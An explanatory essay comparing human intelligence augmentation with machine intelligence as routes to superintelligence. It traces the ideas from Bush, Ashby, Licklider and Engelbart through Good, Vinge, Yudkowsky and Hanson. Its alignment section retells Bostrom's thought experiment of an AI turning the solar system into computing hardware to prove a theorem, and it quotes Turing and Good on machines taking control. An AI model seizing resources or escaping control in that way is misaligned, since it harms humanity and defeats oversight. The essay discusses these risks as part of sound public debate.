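# Enhancing human minds or building thinking machines: two routes to superhuman intelligence, and how experts and the public choose between them

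## The two routes and three ways of choosing between them

Superintelligence means any intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have discussed two broad routes to it. One is intelligence augmentation, which increases what human minds can do by any means, from software to genetic enhancement. The other is machine intelligence, a system that does cognitive work by itself.

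A problem from computer science shows the difference between the two routes. 3SUM is the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time that grows with the square of the list's length, so a list twice as long takes four times as long, and decades of work had improved on this only slightly. Suppose a funder wants a faster method. It could enhance a team of theorists with better software, a drug that keeps them alert, perhaps one day implants, or younger colleagues whose parents selected them as embryos for their genes. The team would still do the thinking, however far the enhancement went. Alternatively, the funder could leave the problem to a machine.

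Something close to the second happened in 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm whose running time on a list of n numbers grows as n<sup>1.9992</sup>, compared with n<sup>2</sup> for the textbook method. On a million numbers that saves about one percent, before counting the method's enormous overheads, but the algorithm refuted a standard hypothesis that no such improvement exists. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, discovered it. The two theorists had tried related approaches earlier and failed. Once they had Claude's algorithm, they worked to understand, simplify and extend it.

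### Where help ends and replacement begins

IEEE's *Intelligence Augmentation*, a reference page from the engineers' association, defines augmentation as technology enhancing a human who remains the primary agent. This definition is fairly clear in general but hard to apply to a particular piece of work. Older writing often uses the term "intelligence amplification", or IA, and the idea of computers as aids to thought goes back to pioneers such as J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart around 1960.

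In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model how the US National Security Agency had produced the "seeds", numbers it supplied for encryption standards that now protect much of the web. The agency had never explained this, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model found the answer in less than half an hour, without hints from the employee. It rejected the story that the seeds came from a joke phrase, tested 34 combinations of random number generators typical of the 1990s, found one that fitted, and ran that generator backwards to find the clock times that had started it.

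The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is harder to assign to one route. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in November 2026 after working on it with Claude, and that two independent groups confirmed it. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he chose two ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." That looks like augmentation at the start and machine intelligence by the end. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile drafted some 900 pages toward a rival proof without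 AI.

So the same AI system can belong to either route, depending on how much of the thinking its user still does. Someone who tells a pollster they favour "AI" may mean either one.

### Ways of making people more capable

Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define cognitive enhancement as the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". Tool augmentation works through external systems, such as software, displays and AI assistants, while biological enhancement changes the brain or body itself. They write that the most dramatic gains up to 2009 had come from outside biology, mainly from computing. They also place education and caffeine on the same spectrum as any future implant.

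Drugs typically improved laboratory test scores by 10 to 20 percent, and Bostrom and Roache thought it unclear how much of that would carry over to real work. Mnemonic tricks, a kind of tool, could improve performance on a specific memory task by more than 1,000 percent. But a drug that improves working memory may help with every task that relies on it, while a trick for memorising digits helps only with digits. General-purpose AI assistants, which came later, are also tools but are useful across a very wide range of work. Drugs can also help one mental function while impairing another. For example, a stimulant that keeps someone awake prevents the consolidation of memories that happens during sleep.

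A brain-computer interface connects a brain to a computer, which reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. In the survey *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of genetic enhancement, explains why it is difficult to enhance intelligence this way. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million. Electrodes currently kill more neurons than they record. Nobody knows what program the computer should run to help a brain think, so Benson-Tilsen finds it more promising to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, either in distant areas of one brain or in the brains of two people.

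Genetic methods mostly act before birth. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by IVF, and the parents choose among them using a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The gain depends on how good the score is and how many embryos there are. Gene editing changes the DNA itself, so it isn't limited to the variants the embryos happen to have. Editing the brain cells of adults is also conceivable, but Benson-Tilsen expects a much weaker effect, since many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the brain has passed its early windows for learning. With any method applied to embryos, the benefits are delayed until the child grows up.

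Groups can also become more capable without any change in their members. Bostrom and Roache count the web, e-mail, peer-reviewed journals and the convention against personal attacks in argument as enhancements of collective cognition. Benson-Tilsen adds git, which programmers use to combine their changes to shared code.

### How far the IQ scale reaches

People who propose enhancing human minds usually state their goals in IQ points. A test publisher gives an IQ test to a sample of the population and scales the results so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ score therefore shows where someone ranks among other people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence, so the difference in intelligence between scores of 100 and 115 may not equal the difference between 145 and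 160.

If scores follow the bell curve exactly, high ones thin out very fast:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | about 1 in a billion |
| 205 | 7 | about 1 in 800 billion |

A sample of 2,000 people would contain about three who score 145 or more and most likely nobody at 160, so the publisher has almost no one to calibrate the top of the scale with. The last two rows come purely from the formula, which predicts that among eight billion humans there are about eight people at 190 and nobody at 205. Yet Benson-Tilsen's stated goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 205. That number shows how large a change Benson-Tilsen wants, but no test could confirm that anyone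 had reached it, and no one knows what such a person would be able to do.

Even within its range, the IQ scale captures only part of what matters. Bostrom and Roache call IQ an imperfect measure of general cognitive capacity, but one that correlates with health, education and a lower risk of accidents. Benson-Tilsen, who cares most about philosophical problem-solving, creativity and wisdom, accepts it as a very imperfect stand-in that researchers can at least measure. IQ is even less suitable for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so we can learn something about them from a single score. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

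### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, belongs to both routes. It means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2014 in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would use the images to map the connections between neurons. Researchers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

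Human brain emulation remains far off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists three things an emulation needs: recordings of brain activity, a map of brain structure, and a working model with some kind of body. Mapping is the most advanced of these. Researchers have connection maps of fly brains and have imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see individual synapses. Recording is less advanced. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

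Emulation could belong to either route, depending on whether one classifies it by its origin or its result. It starts from a human mind, and a good enough copy would keep that person's beliefs, desires and personality, so Benson-Tilsen lists it among the ways of amplifying human intelligence. The result would be software that its operators could speed up, duplicate and edit, and Bostrom counts emulation as a path to machine intelligence. The disagreement raises the philosophical question of whether the emulation is still the person, in which case a person is still doing the thinking.

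An imperfect copy would be harder to classify and more worrying. Bostrom expected crude emulations to come before faithful ones and to yield a "distorted human-ish mind". He also thought that work on emulation would probably lead to AI that borrows parts of the brain's design before it produced even a crude emulation. Benson-Tilsen sees a risk of distortion because the structures beneath the cortex, which have much to do with what people value, are more varied and harder to model than the cortex. Engineers who filled the gaps with whatever made the emulation run could end up with a capable mind whose values differed from those of the person they scanned.

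### Alignment

That worry is one case of alignment, the problem of making a powerful mind pursue what its makers or humanity want. Bostrom called it the control problem in 2014. In a scenario from his book *Superintelligence*, which Understanding AI retells, someone asks an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof. It does this without malice, because more computing power serves its only goal and nobody wrote into that goal that people need the planet. Nothing like this happened when Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026, but Bostrom's scenario concerns a system with far greater power to act on the world.

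People can have bad aims too, and enhancement could make them better at pursuing those aims. But an enhanced person starts with recognisably human motives, which other people have long experience of judging and restraining. The makers of a machine have to give it aims through design or training, then find out whether they succeeded.

### A forecast, a preference and a personal decision

People who argue about the two routes often mix up three questions. The first is which route will reach superintelligence sooner, which is a forecast that events can prove wrong. The second is which route society should pursue, which is a matter of preference, so two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about it. The third is whether you would use an enhancement yourself, which depends on your own body, money and tolerance for risk.

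In his 2014 article, Bostrom separated his forecast from his preference. He defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and professed no strong opinion on when it would arrive. He also wrote that nobody knew which path would get there first. But he found it perhaps most attractive to enhance human biology before building superintelligent machines. He did not expect enhanced people to keep up with the machines. He thought smarter people would advance computer science faster and so bring the machines sooner, but he judged this worthwhile because more competent people would oversee the transition.

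People's policy preferences can also differ from their personal decisions. Bostrom and Roache argue that the benefit of an enhancement depends so much on a person's values and circumstances that individuals will often be the best judges of whether to use one. Whether the state should fund research or subsidise access is a separate question, because small changes in ability across a whole population could have large economic effects. A voter might support subsidies for an enhancement drug without wanting to take it, and a student might take the drug while hoping that nobody else gets it.

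The personal question also changes with the method of enhancement. An adult who takes a drug accepts the risk for themselves, while parents who select or edit an embryo decide for a child who cannot consent. The personal question hardly arises for machines, because even people who decline to use an AI assistant would have to live in a world with superintelligent machines if they were built.

Ruth, a hypothetical vet of fifty-two, expects machines to reach superhuman intelligence first, because AI systems improve every few months and a child born from a selected embryo today would not leave school until the 2040s. She would still rather see governments slow the machines down and spend the money on making people more capable, since she trusts clever people more than clever software. But she would refuse an implant or a memory drug herself, because she is happy with her memory and has seen enough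 surgery. These three views are consistent, but a pollster who asked about only one of them could record her as expecting machines to win, as supporting enhancement or as rejecting it.

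## Computers as aids to thought or as independent thinkers, 1945 to 1980

Both routes took their modern shape in the first decades of the electronic computer. Some people wanted computers to help humans think, and others wanted computers to think for themselves. The two groups read each other's work and, in the United States, often depended on the same sponsor. Several people expected both efforts to succeed, one after the other.

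### Bush's memex

The American engineer Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of some six thousand scientists during the Second World War and, as it was ending, suggested what they might do next. Researchers were publishing far more than anyone could find, let alone read. Bush recalled that the world had lost sight of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for a generation because Mendel's paper never reached the few people who could have built on it.

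Bush (1945), in *As We May Think*, imagined a remedy called the memex, a desk with screens, a keyboard and a microfilm library so compact that an owner who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Its more original feature was that it linked documents by association, as a mind does, instead of filing each under one heading, as a library index does. The owner would put two documents side by side and tap a key, and the machine would mark each with the other's number. After that, the owner could call up either document from the other by pressing a button.

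A series of these links made a trail. In Bush's example, a memex owner wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outdid the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own analysis. Years later, when a friend remarks on how stubbornly people resist innovations, the owner calls up the trail within moments and copies it for the friend's memex.

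The owner does all the thinking here, and Bush believed it would stay that way: "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute." But he thought machines could take over repetitive thought, which he defined broadly enough to include formal logic. Someone could feed premises into a suitable device, turn a crank and collect the conclusions. Mathematicians would still use intuition to choose what to try. Bush also suggested, but did not predict, that machines might one day exchange signals directly with the nerves, an early version of the brain-computer interface.

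### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought a machine could do some of the choosing too. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that IQ tests had found few people above 150 and nobody above 200, so he saw little hope that a new Archimedes would solve society's problems. He compared the situation with Roman engineering. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real advance came when James Watt's steam engine drew on power from outside the body. A workman of the 1950s could command a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supplied a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that an amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to 1, would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. That number is meaningless because IQ ranks people against each other, but the comparison still raises the good question of what a machine would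 have to amplify.

Ashby's answer was selection. He argued that producing ideas is easy because any random process will eventually produce all of them. His example was a short trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a set of about 50. Since 50<sup>13</sup> is roughly 2<sup>73</sup>, a sequence of 73 yes-or-no signals can encode it. If a molecule's turn to the left or right counts as one signal, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective rather than more productive, because the child stops writing the false equations.

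One objection was that a machine selects only what its designer built it to select, so it can't outdo the designer. Ashby replied that a small selection by one party can set off a much larger selection by another. In his example, a man chooses Green over Brown, the only other plumber he knows, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits.

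A school timetable shows how this could work with a computer. Suppose a head teacher has to fit six exams into six sessions. The computer generates all 720 possible orders. She tells it to put French first, which leaves 120, and music last, which leaves 24. Maths and physics must not be in consecutive sessions, which leaves 12, and chemistry must come before history, which leaves six. She picks one of these for reasons she didn't enter into the computer, perhaps because she knows which teachers will be tired by Thursday. The computer reduced the options by a factor of 120, or 6.9 bits, and her choice among the remaining six added 2.6 bits. By this measure the computer did most of the selecting, but she decided what counted as a good timetable and made the final choice.

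Ashby's own design gave the person less to do. The user would state some conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and the machine would try one arrangement after another until the conditions held. Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat. Whenever its four needles strayed from the centre, it changed its internal settings, drawing on a table of about 300,000 random combinations, until the needles were stable. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would succeed.

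Despite its name, Ashby's intelligence amplifier was closer to machine intelligence than to augmentation, because its user could state the conditions and then leave the machine to run. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news report on the idea, compared the machine to a bulldozer that amplifies its driver's muscles, but a bulldozer driver steers the whole time.

Its weak point was the time a search could take. A problem with 1,000 components and 100 possible settings for each has 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, far too many for any computer to try. If the components don't affect each other, the machine can settle them one by one in 100,000 trials, which takes just over a day at one trial a second. Ashby thought that social and economic problems could often be split into independent parts like this, but he admitted that nobody had properly investigated the question.

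### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who worked on hearing, wanted the person to stay involved throughout. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, drew graphs and taught an assistant to draw graphs. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting their figures, because no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to notice that he often decided what to work on according to how much clerical work it would take.

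This is thin evidence, as Licklider acknowledged, because he was the only subject. If the figure is right, it also suggests a limit. If a computer did all the preparation instantly, he could spend the whole day on the other 15 percent and get almost seven times as much done. Any further gain would have to come from better or faster thinking. Licklider hoped for some of this too, and wanted the computer to reveal flaws in an argument while its user was still working out what to ask.

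That would require people and computers to work together in real time. In 1960 someone with a problem typically explained it to a programmer, waited days for a turn on the machine and received a long sheet of numbers. Licklider pointed out that nobody could direct a battle that way. He modeled the partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other to reproduce.

In Licklider's proposal, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle events too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and retrieve information. It could suggest courses of action where the statistical basis was firm, but it would play a secondary role in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant. Licklider contrasted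 this with automated systems in which the remaining operators did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. Economists who want AI to assist workers rather than replace them make a similar distinction today.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 years to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. His case for augmentation required only that machine intelligence take a while to arrive.

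### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, had the broadest view of what could be improved. His report for the Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He argued that people are already heavily augmented. Someone with a normal brain but no experience of modern society couldn't borrow a library book or drive through traffic, because they would lack the artifacts, language, methods and training that a culture provides. Engelbart called this combination the H-LAM/T system, short for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

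Engelbart argued that a change in any one part could make changes in the others worthwhile. He gave the example of a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. At first it would only save typing, but a writer who could easily rearrange a draft might start by putting down thoughts in any order, and then take on arguments too complicated to manage on paper. Engelbart also made writing harder by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slow, clumsy and tiring, and people in a hurry had to make their letters bigger. He asked what science and government would have become if no one had ever had anything better to write with. The experiment was not rigorous, but it made plausible his claim that the tools for handling symbols affect which thoughts people bother to pursue.

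The computer would be the next such tool. Engelbart described an architect working at a large screen with a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect places a building on a hillside, specifies the walls and views it from the road above. The computer calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect does the designing, while the computer shows him consequences he would otherwise have discovered too late.

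Some of Engelbart's colleagues joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", Ashby's term. He first rejected the label because he did not plan to make anyone's brain more intelligent. He later accepted it because he saw the amplified intelligence as belonging to the whole system of person, tools and training, rather than to the person alone.

Engelbart's research strategy, later known as bootstrapping, was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He recommended starting with tools for computer programmers, because better programmers could then build better tools. In a passage quoted on the web page *Key Quotes*, he complained that most people who thought about computer aids pictured only a "one-pass improvement". He was more interested in how better handling of symbols would lead to better concepts, which would lead to still better ways of handling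 symbols. The economist Robin Hanson later returned to this idea in arguments about how fast such a loop could run.

In December 1968 Engelbart gave a 90-minute live demonstration of a working system at a computer conference in San Francisco. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, a history of his work, calls the presentation seminal. Using a mouse, a keyboard and a small set of extra keys for the other hand, he edited text, reorganised lists, followed links between documents and shared a screen with a colleague some 30 miles away. The demonstration showed that people could work with a computer continuously, both alone and together. However, Engelbart did not compare how well people solved problems with and without the system, so the larger claim about human intellect remained untested.

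### The case for the independent machine

The rival programme got its name a few years before Licklider and Engelbart published their plans. In August 1955 four researchers asked for funding for ten people to spend two months studying "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

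Licklider divided the work between person and computer, but the Dartmouth proposal had no user. Its technical ideas were still close to Ashby's. McCarthy and colleagues noted that a machine could solve any problem with a mechanical test for right answers by trying every possible answer in order, but this was inefficient, and they wanted a theory of efficient calculation. They also suggested that creative thinking might be competent thinking with some randomness added, as long as intuition guided it. Ashby's amplifier likewise combined a random source with a filter. His paper appeared in a volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two of the four Dartmouth proposers, according to the annotated bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*.

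McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962 and built an AI laboratory there, a few miles from Engelbart's group. The laboratory's researchers worked on computer vision, programs that reasoned in formal logic, and robot arms and vehicles that could operate without a human operator.

The British mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). His wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, explained how machines might surpass people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines,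 which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good overstated his case when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition does imply that the machine could design a better machine, but progress could slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Good also answered the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build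 one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He gave no calculation to support that figure.

Good was very unsure what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth to the world. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He then added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might do enormous harm instead. Yet his opening sentence declared that human survival depended on building one early, so he strongly preferred machine intelligence as well as forecasting it. He also made a good technical guess, that the first ultraintelligent machine would use a vast network of artificial neurons and learn from reinforcement, much as a child does. Today's leading AI models do both.

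Good expected that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, people and computers working in very close partnership would achieve the best intellectual results. The computer would contribute speed and accuracy, and the person imagination. He hoped that by about 1980 the successes of these partnerships would persuade donors to pay for the next stage. Licklider and Good therefore predicted much the same sequence, although Licklider was most excited about the partnership and Good about the ultraintelligent machine that would replace it.

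Engelbart and Good also both described feedback loops. In Engelbart's, people have to learn each new tool and change how they work before they can build the next one, so the pace depends on human learning. In Good's, machines design machines, so if the loop works, there is no obvious reason why human learning would limit its pace.

### One sponsor, then two fields

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up an office for computing research and made Licklider its first director. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, explains that the military wanted more flexible command and control systems, and that Licklider emphasized time-sharing. Time-sharing lets many people use one large computer at once, as if each had it to themselves. Licklider had argued in 1960 that a computer was too fast and too expensive to work with just one person. His idea of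 a network of "thinking centers" also helped lead to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

Time-sharing served both camps. Engelbart's architect needed a computer that responded immediately. AI researchers did too, because their experimental programs failed constantly and they wanted to fix them on the spot. McCarthy had been an early advocate of time-sharing. ARPA later supported his laboratory at Stanford, Engelbart's at SRI and, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Project MAC, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age* gives two readings of the name MAC, "multiaccess computer" and "machine-aided cognition". The second would also describe Licklider's aim. He expected augmentation to come first and machine intelligence later, so he did not have to choose between them when he handed out money.

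The two groups drifted apart largely because they measured success differently. An AI researcher could test how well a program played chess or proved theorems alone, and human help would have spoiled the test. Licklider, for example, mentioned a geometry program that worked about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. A researcher in Engelbart's tradition had to study the person and the computer together, which required psychology and design more than logic, and the results depended on how much training the person had received.

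Money and commerce widened the gap. After 1969 Congress pressed the Pentagon to pay only for research with a clear military purpose. Engelbart's laboratory lost its ARPA support during the 1970s, and some of his staff left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. Xerox and later companies adopted the mouse and the screen full of text but were less interested in his demanding methods and training. His left-hand keypad, which required users to press several keys at once, never became as popular as the mouse. Buyers wanted machines they could use on the first day, while Engelbart had cared more about what people could do after years of practice.

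AI researchers began holding their own international conference in 1969. The first major conference on what became human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, took place in 1982. A few people worked in both fields. Allen Newell, who helped create some of the earliest AI programs in the 1950s, also co-wrote one of the founding textbooks of human-computer interaction, published in 1983.

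By 1980, the Air Force group's date, both traditions had produced results. In 1979 a program defeated the world backgammon champion. According to the introduction to a later reprint of his paper, Ashby would have been delighted. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale the same year. When a user changed one number, it recalculated the numbers that depended on it, the sort of work that had taken up most of Licklider's day in 1957.

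## Which route would come first, and which should, 1993 to 2014

Licklider and Good both expected people working with computers to lead for a while before machines overtook them. In the 1990s some writers began to ask whether this partnership might reach superhuman intelligence by itself. At first they argued mainly about which route would succeed sooner. By 2011 they were also arguing about which should come first, because many had come to fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe.

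### A head start for the human brain

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, made the best-known case that augmentation was the shorter route. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought nothing people knew beforehand would help them predict what came after it.

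Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that each person and computer together counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Most people thought only of the computer, but Vinge thought "Intelligence Amplification" was very likely a much easier route than pure AI.

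Vinge's main reason was that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. An AI researcher would have to work out what people really are and then build all of it into a machine, whereas someone enhancing a person starts with a mind that already sees, talks and plans. He also thought that every improvement in finding and sharing information adds to what people can do, so enhancement was already well under way, mostly through engineers who didn't see their work as a route to superintelligence. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

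Most of the projects he proposed suited an ordinary computer science department. He wanted programs that let people steer searches engineers normally left to the machine, and decision aids that took guidance from their users as well as giving it. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might lead to the Singularity before anything else. System administrators already relied so heavily on advice from strangers on Usenet, an early discussion network, that he doubted they could keep their computers running without it.

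Vinge was more cautious about connecting computers directly to brains. A link of only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and the brain might learn to use it even if the electrodes were slightly out of place. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely, and nobody knew enough about the fine structure of the visual system. Adding a fast channel while keeping the brain's existing ones would be much harder still. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection.

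The argument that enhancing human minds is the easier route depends on where each route starts. Enhancement has a huge head start because it begins with a human brain, but how far it can go also depends on how much of that brain anyone can change. A workstation doesn't change the brain, so a person using one outperforms an unaided person only on tasks where the workstation helps. The intelligence test example doesn't settle how far enhancement can go, because a perfect score can't show how much further someone could go.

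Vinge's other premise, that AI researchers would first have to find out what people are, has not held up. Developers trained today's leading AI models on vast amounts of text without a theory of how people think. The internet amplified people, as Vinge expected, but it also supplied much of that text.

By 2010 Vinge had changed his emphasis. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same dates but wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. However good the networks became, they would connect only a few billion people, while machines had much more room to grow. Enhancing humans might therefore be easier to start but have a lower limit. His date of 2030 has not yet passed, and the most striking signs that superhuman intelligence may arrive by then have come mainly from machines.

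### Upgrading a brain or writing a program

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered both routes at the start of his career and chose machines. He explained why in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He advised anyone who preferred to enhance people to ask whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that they wouldn't become attached to an option they didn't have.

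He began with a deliberately extreme proposal that researchers emulate a person's brain and gradually upgrade the copy until it is superintelligent, all before anyone builds an AI. The computer would need considerably more power than a brain has, because it would have to simulate every biological quirk that affects thinking. By the time researchers could scan a brain in enough detail, they would have spent years studying very detailed pictures of neural circuits. To upgrade the copy, they would also have to understand how the brain's main functions produce intelligence. People with that much computing power and knowledge would have more than they needed to build an AI, so somebody would probably build one first.

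Yudkowsky also thought the brain was poorly suited to upgrading. Natural selection adapted its parts to work together within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. People improve themselves by learning, but their brains have changed little in ten thousand years. An AI could rewrite its own code from scratch and run on hardware faster than neurons, which fire around 200 times a second. Its owner could copy it as soon as it had learned something, whereas each new human expert has to start as a baby. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be easier to build a Boeing 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or graft jet engines onto one.

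He didn't think modest enhancement would help much with the greatest dangers. A treatment that raised an average person's IQ to 140 would produce someone of a kind the world already has. On the bell curve, about one person in 260 scores that high, or some 30 million people. To add something new, an enhancement would have to take someone beyond the cleverest people alive. Otherwise it might be cheaper to find one of those people and ask them to work on the problem.

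The comparison with the 747 is convincing for methods that require an understanding of the brain. Embryo selection doesn't require one, because a polygenic score can be useful even if nobody knows what most of the genes do. Yudkowsky also doubted the biological methods because regulators might not approve experiments on people, evolution had left many design flaws to work around, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. These are mostly reasons to expect delay, and he admitted that he was not very confident that AI would be either easier or safer.

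Events since 2014 support Yudkowsky's forecast. Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, let alone upgrading one, while AI models have helped to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. He also thought an AI had one great safety advantage over an enhanced person, because its makers could design it to stay stable as it improved itself, though they would have to work with the precision of "an exact art". In practice, developers train their models on data and feedback and cannot simply write the goals they want into the code, so AI has advanced without that safety advantage. Yudkowsky still denies that enhanced people could keep up with AI, but he says humanity should be enhancing people anyway, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a web page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his later book with Nate Soares.

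### Could a team with better tools outrun the world?

Yudkowsky's forecast leaves out tool augmentation, which leaves the brain unchanged. Engelbart had hoped people could use each improvement in their tools to make the next. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked how far such a loop could have taken him. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which they argued about it.

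Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other, much as a better text editor helps programmers write a better compiler, which then helps them build a better editor. UberTool keeps its best tools secret and improves them until its costs are so low that it can enter almost any industry and dominate it. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often do improve each other, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By his count, only three in human history had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

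Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. He saw before most people that computers were unusually useful for making better tools, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he had the kind of head start that is supposed to make this possible. Yet by the time the team broke up, its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

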